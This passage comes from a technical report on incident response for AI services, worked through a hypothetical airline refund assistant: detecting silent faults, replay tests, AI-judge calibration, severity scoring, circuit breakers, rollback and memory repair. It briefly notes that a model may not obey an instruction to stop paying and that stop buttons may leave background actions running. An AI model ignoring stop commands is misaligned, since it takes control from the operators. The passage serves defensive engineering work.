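The guides cover cascades best. OWASP's definition of an AI incident's blast radius (how much one fault affects) includes every application that relies on the faulty output and the number of people or decisions that output influenced. Responders who applied this definition to the airline would trace the fault from the index to the passengers, which the Poison-RAG playbook doesn't have them do.

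The guides mostly treat ordinary updates as something to monitor, and even then they often present a change as a possible attack. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging model deployments and updates to detect unauthorised deployments, tampering and compromised systems. OWASP lists a shift in behaviour after retraining as a sign of data poisoning. A responder following either guide might spend the first hours looking for an intruder when an approved update had caused the problem.

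The guides cover supplier changes in even less detail. A company can adapt the advice on alternative systems to an outage, but it gets little help with a provider that withdraws a model for 18 days or a payment company that starts expressing amounts in cents. None of the coalition's sample playbooks covers either case.

Most of the worked material in these guides concerns attacks. The coalition has six playbooks, OWASP has three chapters on particular kinds of event, and the AI Safety Institute has three scenarios. Eleven of these twelve concern attacks, and the other covers the mislabelled training data. All five of the coalition's case studies are also attacks. By contrast, In-Q-Tel found no attacker in 95% of the older incidents it examined. The imbalance is largely deliberate, because the coalition and OWASP set out to write security guidance. It becomes a problem when a company adopts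 one of these guides as its whole plan for AI incidents.

Two US documents cover narrower ground. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in January 2025, describes how companies and the government can voluntarily share information on AI-related security incidents and vulnerabilities. NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. According to the AI Safety Institute, the profile's response measures include analysing model logs and suspending a compromised system's autonomy. The airline could also suspend its assistant's autonomy after a malfunction, letting it draft replies while a person approves every payment.

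### One plan or two

Microsoft, OWASP and the AI Safety Institute advise companies to build on their existing response plans. Others separate attacks from malfunctions, as NIST does in its two workstreams. In *Expect the unexpected*, Kumakaw makes a similar distinction at Google, defining cybersecurity incidents by the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system, and AI incidents by a model's output and logic.

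The best reason for a single plan is that responders often don't know at first what kind of incident they have. The AI Safety Institute observes that many AI incidents first appear as cybersecurity incidents, and only later analysis points to an anomaly in the AI. Responders couldn't tell from the airline's wrong refunds whether an engineer or an intruder had changed the files. With two plans, they would have to choose one before knowing the cause, and a wrong choice would waste time. Much of the early work is also the same for both kinds of incident. Microsoft argues that clear ownership, quick containment, early escalation and honest communication apply to AI incidents as they do to others.

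The best reason for a separate plan is that the work differs once responders have ruled out an attack. A security team can finish when it has removed the intruder and secured the systems. After a bad rebuild, the airline has to correct wrong refunds, which requires people who know the fare rules. OWASP recommends a backup communication channel outside the company's own systems, which is useful if an intruder may be reading its messages. After a bad rebuild, the airline should tell its call centre quickly so that staff stop repeating the assistant's mistakes.

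The coalition's framework also shows that a shared plan can cover malfunctions poorly. Its summary includes them, but its triage list barely covers them and its sample playbooks omit them. A company that extends its security plan would therefore need to write complete procedures for malfunctions, with their own triggers, evidence and conditions for closing the incident.

Starting with the same steps for every incident and then following separate procedures would keep most of the advantages of both. The airline could use one reporting line and one commander to hold payments and preserve the records. If the evidence then suggested that the rebuild was the cause, the refunds team would take over the repair and correct passengers' accounts, while the security team finished checking who had changed the files.

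## Detecting a fault and deciding how serious it is

Somebody has to notice that refunds are going wrong before the airline can hold payments. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers and customers, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Of the alarms that monitors raised, 11.0% were false for generative AI services, compared with 3.8% for other cloud services.

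This gap exists partly because the services were new. Almost half (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. The figures may have improved since early 2024.

One monitor in the study raises an alarm if more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. It would miss the airline's bad rebuild, because a wrong refund counts as a successful call. Even a monitor that counted wrong refunds as failures would not raise an alarm at an error rate of 3% if it used the same threshold.

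Monitors help with the faults they can detect. One monitor included a count of error messages in its alarm, and one of those messages showed that an application's keys had expired. Incidents found by monitors went to the right team on the first attempt 90.7% of the time, while 14.3% of those reported by people had to be moved to another team.

### What the chain should record

Each kind of failure shows up in different records.

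| Signal | Failure it can reveal | What the airline might see |
|---|---|---|
| Version of every component, prompt and setting | Update regression | Wrong refunds begin the morning after an index rebuild |
| Retrieved documents, with dates and similarity scores | Update regression in the index | Fare rules carry last year's date |
| Tool calls, with amounts, response times and retries | Service-chain breakage, load cascade | Passengers receive a hundredth of the approved amount |
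| Routing decisions and permissions in force | Control-plane misconfiguration | Refund requests in Spanish reach the baggage chatbot |
| Sampled outputs with quality scores | Update regression, content cascade | Errors rise on tickets that combine several airlines |
| User complaints, by time and topic | Any kind, but often late | Several passengers quote the same outdated rule |

To recognise a content cascade, engineers have to find the same error in the records of several components.

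Some of these records allow an automatic check on every request. In their test system, Paul and Nandy required the retrieved documents to have an average similarity to the question of at least 0.62. That minimum would have caught the mismatched index, whose average fell to 0.41. This check and a second one, which compared the answer with the documents, together caught 73% of the silent faults that Paul and Nandy introduced and added about 120 milliseconds per request.

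Neither check would catch last year's fare rule, because it resembles the passenger's question as closely as this year's rule does and fully agrees with the wrong answer. A date check would catch it. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes faults that no available signal could reveal from faults that nobody has set up a check for. The bad rebuild is the second kind, because the files already contained the dates.

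A quality score can also measure the wrong thing. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8% over 100 turns of conversation, while its stability score rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model can score high on stability by repeating the same wrong answer. The airline's score therefore has to compare each decision with the correct refund rather than with the model's other answers.

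### How many decisions the airline has to check

Suppose staff who know the fare rules check 200 randomly chosen refund decisions a day. To tell an error rate *p*₁ from an error rate *p*₂, they need roughly this many decisions from each version of the assistant:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). For error rates of 2% and 3%, *n* is about 3,800. If the airline already has that many checked decisions from the old version, checking as many from the new version will take 19 days. By then the new version will have made about 3,800 more wrong decisions than the old one would have. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% takes only about 770 decisions, or four days.

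Counting complaints might be quicker. Suppose 2% of passengers who receive a wrong decision complain the same day. A rise in the error rate from 2% to 3% would increase complaints from eight a day to twelve. If the airline knew its usual daily number of complaints accurately, it could detect the change in four or five days with the same significance and power, because passengers see all 20,000 decisions and the staff see only 200. But people who receive too much money seldom complain, and a storm that cancels flights would also increase complaints.

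Watching groups of requests separately can save far more time. If all the extra errors fell on the 2,000 daily requests about combined tickets, the error rate in that group would rise from 2% to 12%. Staff could detect this by checking about 100 decisions per version in that group. A random daily sample of 200 requests includes only about 20 about combined tickets, so detection would take five days. If staff devoted half their checks to combined tickets, it would take one day.

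The drawback is more false alarms. If the airline tested 20 unaffected groups at 5% significance, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Dividing the 5% among the groups solves this, but raises the number of checks for combined tickets from about 100 to 190. Repeating a test every day and stopping at the first significant result also causes extra false alarms, so the airline should decide in advance when to test.

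### Replaying the same requests on both versions

The airline can also run stored requests through the old and new versions and compare the two decisions for each request. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends McNemar's test for this comparison. The test uses only the flips, which are the requests that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the versions are equally good, a flip is as likely to be an improvement as a loss.

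The number of requests needed is about (1.96 + 0.84)² × *f* / *d*², where *f* is the share of requests that flip and *d* is the difference in error rates. All the rows below are for a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%.

| Old right, new wrong | Old wrong, new right | Requests to replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | About 790 |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | About 1,570 |
| 2% | 1% | About 2,350 |
| 2.9% | 1.9% (errors unrelated) | About 3,800 |

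Replaying therefore reduces the number of requests needed only if the versions tend to fail on the same ones. Even when it doesn't, the airline can replay thousands of requests in hours instead of waiting for new ones to arrive.

Comparing both versions on the same requests also reduces the work for staff. When the versions make the same decision, both are right or both are wrong, so staff need to check only the requests on which they differ. In the third row, that is between 70 and 95 requests out of 2,350. If 47 of those differences were losses and 24 were improvements, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time.

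An alarm that counts flips in either direction could go off when nothing is wrong. Kübler and colleagues reran Llama 3.1 8B, changing either nothing or only the serving software or hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of its scored answers flipped, but its accuracy did not fall significantly.

They also recommend dropping test questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran one model ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 on which its score never changed. The remaining questions included 86% to 89% of the flips caused by two compressed versions of the model. The airline could do the same to compare drafting models, but not to test its index, because the drafting model may get a simple ticket right every time and still get it wrong when it reads last year's rule.

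Replay also fails if both versions use the same bad index, since both will make the same mistake. So the airline has to store the old index as well as the old prompt, and it can't replay anything on a model the provider has retired.

### When an AI judge does the checking

An AI judge could check all 20,000 decisions each day, but its mistakes would distort the measured error rate. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong decisions and 2% of right ones. If the true error rate is *e*, the judge will flag a share *r* = 0.8*e* + 0.02(1 − *e*) of all decisions. It flags 3.6% of decisions when the true error rate is 2%, and 4.3% when the true rate is 3%.

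Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse this calculation. If *s* is the share of wrong decisions that the judge flags and *g* is the share of right ones it flags, the corrected error rate is (*r* − *g*) / (*s* − *g*). To estimate *s* and *g*, the airline needs people to label a sample of decisions. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same two numbers to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of decisions the judge flags, so an airline that wanted an alarm at 3% real errors would set it at 4.3% flagged.

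The correction saves less human work than it seems to. If people labelled 500 decisions as right and the judge flagged 2% of them, the uncertainty in *g* alone would make the corrected error rate uncertain by about 1.5 percentage points either way, which is too much to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 3%. Reducing that uncertainty to half a point would take about 4,700 labelled decisions, more than the 3,800 that people would have to check without a judge.

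If the airline only wants to know whether the new version is worse, the errors in *g* cancel out, provided the judge treats both versions alike. But if the new model's writing style leads the judge to flag 3% of its right decisions instead of 2%, the flagged share rises by about one percentage point even though no more refunds are wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using one calibration for several models without a specific justification. It adds that even a modest remaining bias can make the worse of two similar models look better.

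A judge may also detect a fault without alerting anyone. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines test conversations with an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic gate, which decides whether a conversation passes, flagged none.

In a set of 220 conversations, the judge did note a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or order confirmation. The judge's form had no category for either, so the judge filed 113 of those 114 under "brand voice". The gate did not use the judge's scores anyway. It failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

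No formula can correct a gate that always reports zero, so the airline could test its alarm by regularly adding decisions it knows to be wrong and checking that someone receives an alert.

### Harm before detection

The number of requests a fault affects before detection is the daily volume times the share of requests affected times the days until detection. If a silent fault affects 3% of the airline's 20,000 daily requests and goes undetected for 4.2 days, the average time to detection in Paul and Nandy's collection, it produces about 2,500 wrong results. A total outage that the airline detects after 12 minutes causes about 170 failed requests.

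An outage continues after somebody detects it, so the real number of failed requests would usually be higher. The outage would have to last about three hours to affect as many requests as the silent fault. The harm also differs, because a passenger who sees an error message can try again later, but one who is wrongly refused may give up.

### A triage procedure

When somebody suspects a fault, responders should first limit the harm and then look for the cause, starting with the quickest checks.

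1. Stop irreversible actions. The airline holds payments and final refusals, while the assistant continues to accept requests.
2. Compare every component with the last known-good state, the most recent recorded set of versions and settings that passed its tests. List each difference and when it took effect.
3. Check the status pages of the model provider, the payment company and other suppliers, and send each service a test request with a known answer.
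4. Replay the failing requests several times on both the old and the new versions, using a test copy that can't make payments.
5. Return one component at a time to its known-good version, and see whether the errors stop.
6. Record the kind of failure and how confident the responders are.

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends at least one containment measure that staff can carry out within an hour of declaring an incident. The refund assistant handles about 830 requests an hour, so the airline would want to hold payments within minutes.

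For the bad rebuild, step 2 would immediately show that only the index had changed. This makes the index the most likely cause of the errors but doesn't prove it, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Step 3 is quick but can also mislead. A status page may show no problem early in an outage, so the test request is better evidence.

Responders can easily misread the replays in step 4 unless they run them on both the old and new versions. Suppose the new version gets 3% of decisions wrong at random, and 20 passengers complain. If an engineer replays each of their requests five times on the old version, nearly all 100 runs may be right, and she may conclude that the update caused the errors. But the new version would also get about 97 of 100 right, because those requests had failed only by chance. If last year's fare rule were to blame, nearly all the replays on the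 new version would be wrong, but few on the old version would be.

Swapping components in step 5 can narrow the cause to one component. If the airline restores last week's index and the errors stop, it should put the new index back and check that they return. The result is harder to interpret when two changes are involved. If the errors appear only when both changes are present, as when a new drafting model puts amounts in bold and a new payment tool accepts only bare numbers, undoing either one stops them. If each change causes the errors by itself, responders have to undo both. Testing every combination of old and new versions for five components would take 32 trials (2⁵), so responders should start with the components that changed most recently.

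Engineers who run their own models can use the same approach inside the serving software. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the intermediate results of a faulty program with those of a correct one. On a set of real silent errors, the system found the cause at the first attempt 80% of the time. It also found four new errors that developers later confirmed. The airline can't inspect its provider's model this way, but it can compare what passes between its own components. Without such comparisons, according to *FailureAtlas* (2026), a silent bug may look like an occasional drop in "model quality" that nobody can trace to a cause.

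The confidence level in step 6 matters because one symptom can have many causes. Chen and colleagues list faulty hardware, wrong settings, code defects and misuse as possible causes of unexpected model output. The airline could record high confidence if the errors stop after a swap and return when it reverses the swap, medium if the timing and the replays both support the diagnosis, and low if only one of them does. After a successful swap, its entry for the rebuild might be "update regression, high confidence; content cascade, high confidence". If the evidence fits no kind of failure, responders should write "unknown" and keep looking.

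### A severity scale

Sidhu and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to classify AI incidents for triage. The scale below is a proposal for a service like the airline's. It gives each incident up to three points for each of five factors.

| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to each person affected | None | Delay or annoyance | Lost money or privacy | Injury, or loss of home or livelihood |
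| Reversibility | Nothing to undo | One automatic correction | Staff must review each case | Nobody can undo it |
| Rate of spread, in people per hour | Fewer than 1 | 1 to 9 | 10 to 99 | 100 or more |
| Services that depend on the faulty component | One | Two or three | Four or more | Other organisations' services too |
| Uncertainty | Cause and extent known | Only the extent known | Only the cause known | Neither known |

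A total of 4 or less is low, 5 to 7 medium, 8 to 10 high, and 11 or more critical. Adding points is crude because it treats a point for one factor as equal to a point for any other. An irreversible injury to one person could score only 6, so any incident with 3 points for harm should count as critical whatever its total.

Uncertainty adds points because an incident of unknown extent may turn out to be much larger than it looks. The airline will therefore overrate some incidents at first, and it should rescore them after each triage step.

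Published scales cover some of these factors. Microsoft's guidance weights severity by the system's field of use, the people affected and the nature of the output. Bajaj rates severity on four levels and separately records an incident's reach, in six steps from a single request to the public. The reach scale does not show how fast a fault has spread.

Laws rank incidents by how soon they must be reported. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. The deadlines reflect reversibility but are a poor guide to harm, since the deadline for a death is longer than the one for a disruption. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of these scales ranks an incident higher because its cause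 or extent is still unknown.

Bajaj also proposes a failure budget, which allows customer-facing services five medium-severity failures per 1,000 requests. The airline's normal error rate of 1%, or ten per 1,000, would exceed this budget every day, so the warning would be of little use. In one example, Bajaj also says that a credit service with five weighted failures in 100,000 requests and a budget of one per 1,000 has used 50% of its budget, but the correct figure is 5%.

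### Four incidents on two scales

Suppose the airline has one incident of each kind:

- Cascading model failure: the index rebuild brings back last year's fare rules, which cause 600 wrong decisions a day. Two other services also use the index.
- Update regression: a new drafting model makes 400 more wrong decisions a day than the old one.
- Service-chain breakage: the provider's API is down for an hour, which also stops the baggage chatbot. Requests wait in a queue.
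- Control-plane misconfiguration: for 20 minutes, the drafting model has permission to read other passengers' bookings. The logs show that it opened none.

The last column ranks the same incidents by confidentiality, integrity and availability, counting only unauthorised access, unauthorised changes and loss of service.

| Incident | Harm | Reversibility | Spread | Dependent services | Uncertainty | Total | Rank by confidentiality, integrity and availability |
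|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad index rebuild | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 (high) | 3 |
| Worse drafting model | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 (high) | 4 |
| Provider outage | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 (medium) | 1 |
| Excess permission | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (low) | 2 |

The outage comes first on the security scale because the whole service is unavailable, and the permission comes second because it put confidential data at risk. The worse drafting model comes last because nobody broke in, altered a record or stopped the service, yet it causes hundreds of passengers a day to lose money or receive money the airline doesn't owe them.

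These examples exaggerate the difference between the two scales. A responder who counted any incorrect data as a loss of integrity would rate the rebuild higher on the security scale. If the drafting model had shown passengers one another's bookings, the permission would have rated as serious on both scales, because the disclosure could not be undone.

The score also falls before the work is finished. Once the airline has held payments, found the cause and listed every affected passenger, the bad rebuild's score drops from 10 points to 5. But the airline still has to correct every wrong decision, so it shouldn't close the incident just because the score is lower.

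## Containing the fault and restoring the service

Containment limits further harm before anyone fully knows the cause. The airline can choose from seven actions, listed here from narrowest to widest.

| Action | Use it when | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one document or tool | The logs show which one causes the errors | Requests that need it go to staff | Copies of the document remain elsewhere |
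| Remove write permission | The cause is unknown and the actions are hard to undo | Payments wait | Another component can still pay, or payments already in the queue go out |
| Open a circuit breaker | A component keeps failing, or its output keeps failing quality checks | Requests it would have handled correctly get a substitute answer too | It opens on a false alarm, or closes while the fault remains |
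| Roll back one component | The old version has passed tests with the versions that will stay | The airline loses whatever the update improved | The old version doesn't fit the other components |
| Switch to a fallback model | The main model is down or worse, and the backup has passed its tests | Answers may be weaker | The backup reads the same bad index, or the switch drops a safety check |
| Hand over to people | No automatic alternative is safe | At full volume, about 70 staff on duty at any time | Staff fall behind, or look up the same outdated rules |
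| Stop the service | Nothing narrower limits the harm | No passenger gets an answer | Background jobs keep running |

Responders can start anywhere on the list. When they don't yet know the cause, they can take a broad action first, such as stopping all payments, and narrow it later.

### Blocking a document or freezing payments

For a service that answers from documents, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarantining the suspect data source and validating what the search returns. For an agent, it recommends disabling tools. If the airline blocks only the outdated fare rule, the service can still give wrong answers, because the search always returns a fixed number of passages. It fetches the next closest passage instead, perhaps a rule for another type of ticket, and the drafting model answers from that. Sending requests that depend on the blocked rule to staff would be safer.

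Responders can also replace the document with a backup. In one of the AI Safety Institute's hypothetical scenarios, software detects a tampered list of answers, switches to a backup copy and keeps the call centre running. At the airline, an old copy caused the incident, so responders would have to check the date of any backup first.

The airline can freeze payments while knowing less about the cause. It should revoke the assistant's payment permission in the payment system itself, since a model may fail to follow an instruction to stop paying. The assistant can then keep drafting replies for staff to approve.

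### Circuit breakers that measure quality

A circuit breaker is a switch that stops calls to a component once its failures pass a set threshold. The usual design has three states, and *EffGen* (2026), a software kit for agents, uses the same three. While the breaker is closed, requests pass through. When it opens, callers immediately receive a substitute response instead of waiting for a timeout. After a pause it becomes half-open and lets a few requests through to test whether the component has recovered. *EffGen* gives each provider its own breaker, so a fault at one provider doesn't disable the others.

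Conventional breakers count error codes and timeouts, so they would miss the airline's bad rebuild. They would also miss a fault that *FailureAtlas* documents in gateways, the programs that pass requests to several model providers. A gateway mixed up the numbering of two simultaneous tool calls and merged them into one garbled instruction, but still returned a success code. Paul and Nandy therefore recommend that a breaker for AI also measure quality, such as how relevant the fetched documents are and how coherent the answers are.

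Their own breaker opened after five failures in 30 seconds. The refund assistant receives only about seven requests in that time, so around 70% of them would have to fail for it to open. At an error rate of 3%, the airline makes about one wrong decision every two and a half minutes, so this breaker would almost never open. A quality breaker for the airline needs a longer window.

Suppose the breaker relies on the AI judge from the earlier example, which flags 80% of wrong decisions and 2% of right ones. In a normal hour, with 1% of decisions wrong, it flags about 23 of 830 decisions. If the error rate rises to 3%, it flags about 36.

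| Breaker opens at | Chance of opening in an hour at 3% errors | False alarms at 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 35 flags an hour | About 60% | One every three or four days |
| 45 flags an hour | About 8% | Almost none |

With the lower threshold, the airline would usually detect the fault within an hour or two but would interrupt a healthy service about twice a week. With the higher one, it would take half a day on average to detect the fault. The airline could use both thresholds, holding payments and alerting an engineer at 35 flags, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and taking the assistant out of use at 45.

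Closing the breaker also requires a quality test. Paul and Nandy's breaker waited 30 seconds, which may be enough for an overloaded service to recover but will not fix a bad index. The half-open test should therefore use stored requests with known answers.

Traffic should return gradually after an outage too. *FailureAtlas* describes a test in which a provider returned a brief error to 100 agents. They all retried at the same fixed interval, so together they exceeded the provider's rate limit each time, and 25% of requests failed permanently. Adding a random delay to each retry spreads the load. The airline could likewise release a backlog a few requests at a time.

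### A fault-injection experiment with six components

Paul and Nandy built a test system to measure how well such protections work. It had a query router, a document search, a program that reorders the search results, a language model, a tool runner and an orchestrator. They designed 23 faults, one for each failure mode in their collection of incidents, and triggered each one 100 times with and without each protection.

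| Protection | Measure | Without | With | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Mean number of components a fault reached | 3.8 | 0.4 | Under 2 milliseconds, plus 30 seconds of substitute responses after opening |
| Quality gates between components | Silent faults caught before reaching users | Not given | 73% | 120 milliseconds per request (median) |
| Component isolation | Simultaneous requests affected | 78% | 28% | 18% more memory at peak |
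| Checks on meaning | Errors caught that had passed format checks | Not given | 81% | 80 to 150 milliseconds |
| Three or more protections together | Mean time to recovery | 28.7 minutes | 8.4 minutes | Sum of the costs above |

A quality gate checks each request as it passes between components and can block it, whereas a circuit breaker cuts off the whole component. Isolation gives each component its own memory, connections and rate limit, so a stuck payment tool can't use up the resources that document search needs.

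The delays would hardly matter to the airline. If a refund reply takes six seconds, a gate makes it 2% longer. For faster services, Paul and Nandy suggest running the gates in the background to raise alarms, and holding only high-stakes outputs until the check finishes. The airline could hold payments this way and send answers about opening hours immediately.

The benefits are less certain than the costs. Paul and Nandy compared their protections with a system that had only unstructured monitoring. They acknowledge that production teams often already retry failed calls, waiting longer each time, but they did not test against that. An airline that already does this would probably see its recovery time fall by less than 71%.

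All the results also come from a single system under controlled conditions, using GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, two small models that are now old. The researchers chose both the faults and the protections. If they weighted the 23 faults equally, a rare fault affected the averages as much as a common one. The 8.4 minutes is the time to restore a test system, and doesn't include work such as finding and repaying thousands of passengers.

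Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on another system. The closest independent evidence is *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which successfully injected faults into messages between AI agents in 15,882 runs. In a smaller study of protections, resending lost messages and removing duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% for those two faults, but did little when a message arrived with the wrong content. Checking the content and fetching it again raised success from 55.6% to 100% for incomplete messages, and from 50% to 100% for messages with a corrupted identity. The two methods repaired different failures, which supports Paul and Nandy's case for combining protections.

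Zhou and colleagues also found that, in a simple chain, checking the message and fetching it again recovered all 18 runs when the fault affected only the original message, but none when it also affected the replacement. In the airline's case, a gate that rejects an outdated fare rule and then searches the same index will get the outdated rule again, so it has to use the fare table instead.

### Restoring versions that work together

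A component that worked last month may fail today because the components around it have changed, so a rollback has to restore a set of versions that work together.

Suppose the airline changed its index, prompt and drafting model on Monday. The new index stores each fare rule and its exceptions as separate passages. The new prompt tells the drafting model to search a second time for exceptions, and the new model does so reliably. By Wednesday, wrong decisions have risen from 200 to 600 a day for some other reason. An engineer suspects the new model and restores the old one but keeps the new index and prompt.

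The old model never needed a second search because the old index kept each rule and its exceptions together. It now skips that search on half of the 2,000 daily requests about tickets that combine several airlines, and it answers all of those 1,000 requests wrong.

| Model | Prompt | Index | Did the airline test this set? | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | Yes | 200 |
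| New | New | New | Yes, but the tests missed a fault | 600 |
| Old | New | New | No | At least 1,000 |

Three components with two versions each can form eight combinations, and the airline had tested only two. It should have restored the old model, prompt and index together.

Restoring Monday's copy of the old index would undo any changes to the fare rules since then. The airline needs the old structure with the current rules, which it can get by running the old indexing program on today's documents.

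Two correct repairs can also cancel each other out. Paul and Nandy describe a search that failed because a new index was paired with an old query encoder. Either restoring the old index or upgrading the encoder would have fixed it. If two engineers had each made one of these repairs without telling the other, the old index would have been paired with the new encoder, and the search would still have failed.

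To prevent this, the airline can give every tested set of components a single release number. Each release would cover the model, prompt, index structure, query encoder, data formats, tool settings and routing rules, and the rollback command would restore all of them. Engineers may still need to swap single components to find a cause, but they should do that on a test copy.

Rolling back one component is safe if the airline has already tested the resulting combination of components. For example, the original bad rebuild changed only the index. Last week's index had worked with the same prompt and models, so restoring it alone would return the service to its last known-good state, provided no fare rule had changed during the week.

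### How a fallback causes a second incident

A fallback is the model, rule or human process that takes over when a component is switched off. It can keep a service running while making its answers worse. *CascadeLedger* (2026) tested five policies for dividing requests between a small and a large model. When the large model was unavailable, all five still answered more than 99% of requests, but the best task score fell from 0.72 to 0.66. A team that counted only answered requests would miss this drop in quality.

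The switch can also remove a safeguard. In *RLM-Cascade* (2026), a stronger model verifies a cheaper model's draft, but if the stronger model fails, the software returns the draft unverified. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, but under the same rule the airline would pay unchecked refunds. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a stricter design for a conversational assistant, in which the fallback can't invent actions or bypass safety routing. When the airline's checker isn't working, refunds should wait for a person.

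Switching to a different model rarely helps if the information it receives is wrong or missing. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the model in runs that had failed because of message faults, only 0.2% to 4.5% succeeded. When they gave the agents a second path for the information, 19.3% to 27.0% succeeded.

Without a log of fallbacks, a service could run mostly on its fallback for weeks before anyone noticed. *CascadeRec* (2026) describes a recommendation service that switches to a simpler ranking whenever a model times out or produces output the software can't read. Users never see an error, so the service logs every fallback and its cause. In offline tests, unreadable output alone made up between 0.1% and 10% of responses, depending on the model and the catalogue.

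An untested fallback can turn a false alarm into a real incident. Suppose the airline's quality breaker opens by chance while the assistant is working normally. Requests go to a backup model that last passed its tests six months ago. Since then, the airline has changed its payment tool to accept only bare numbers. The backup model puts the amount in bold type, so the tool rejects it and refunds stop.

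Running the backup on 1% of ordinary traffic, or 200 requests a day, would have revealed the problem. The airline can also test the switch by causing faults in a test copy. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) introduces software that sits between an agent and its tools and can inject silent hangs, badly structured data or values that look valid but are wrong. Wrong values are the most useful test for a quality breaker because they produce no error code.

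Responders should treat a containment action as a trial and reverse it if the measurements get worse. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called STRATUS that automates this. It saves the state before each repair step, then uses a severity score to decide whether to keep or undo the step.

### Handing over to people or stopping completely

If a refund takes five minutes by hand, one employee can handle 12 an hour, and the airline would need about 70 people on duty to handle 830 an hour. If it can hand over only the tickets that combine several airlines, it needs seven people. Staff should work from the fare table in the booking system, because searching the document index would bring up the same outdated rules.

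The airline may have to stop the whole service if nobody can prevent the assistant from making payments. But a stop button may block only new requests while a background program continues to send approved payments. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) cites SoundGate, a system that measures whether a stop command suppresses outside effects. The airline could do a simple version of this on a test copy of the service by pressing stop and watching the test payment account for an hour.

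### What rollback leaves behind

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's knowledge from the changes it has made in the outside world, because the two need different repairs. Restoring the airline's index would repair neither, since the assistant's memory may still contain conclusions drawn from the old rules, payments may be queued, and some passengers already have the money.

Suppose the assistant keeps notes on frequent flyers in its stored memory. After reading last year's rule, it noted that a passenger's ticket was non-refundable, and a later summary of her account repeated this. Deleting the original note would leave the same claim in the summary.

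*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair method that uses a record of which earlier memories and actions led to each later one. The method removes the faulty memory, deactivates any memories derived from it that have no independent support, and repeats only the steps needed for a new answer. It corrected the answer in 85.3% of 150 test cases, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model decided what to repair. But when the researchers reused the repaired memory, the failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. The airline should therefore test a repaired memory in a new conversation as well as in the one that failed.

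Deleting more can destroy a lot of good information. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which forgetting 1% of conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the system had summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time.

A memory entry sometimes contains both a true fact and a harmful instruction. In an attack test described by *memorywire* (2026), no automatic method could remove such instructions without destroying the facts, so the software sets these entries aside for a person to review. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends quarantining a bad memory and recording its origin before deleting it, because deletion would also remove evidence.

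A payment that the assistant approved before the rollback may still go out afterwards. The airline should hold the queue, label each payment with the release that produced it, and recheck those from the faulty release.

Payments in progress when the fault occurred are harder to deal with, because the airline may not know whether they succeeded. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) let simulated outside services complete a change and then dropped the confirmation. When agents built on two small open-weight models simply retried, they duplicated the change in 53% of trials. Attaching a unique key to each request reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 test tasks used services that recognised the keys. Those three, which included a subscription payment and a wire transfer, had no duplicates. In further tests where the fault occurred halfway through a change with several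 parts, neither retries nor keys worked reliably.

Before the airline resends an uncertain payment, it should ask the payment company whether the first one went through. *ACRFence* (2026) describes a related safeguard for agents restored from a saved state. The software logs every irreversible tool call. If the restored agent makes the same call again, the software returns the recorded result instead of repeating the action. If the amount or recipient has changed, it blocks the call.

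**Refunds already paid or refused.** According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone has a full record of it and the authority to write it back, and no outsider has received or acted on the change. A refund on a passenger's card fails the last condition, so the airline can only compensate for it.

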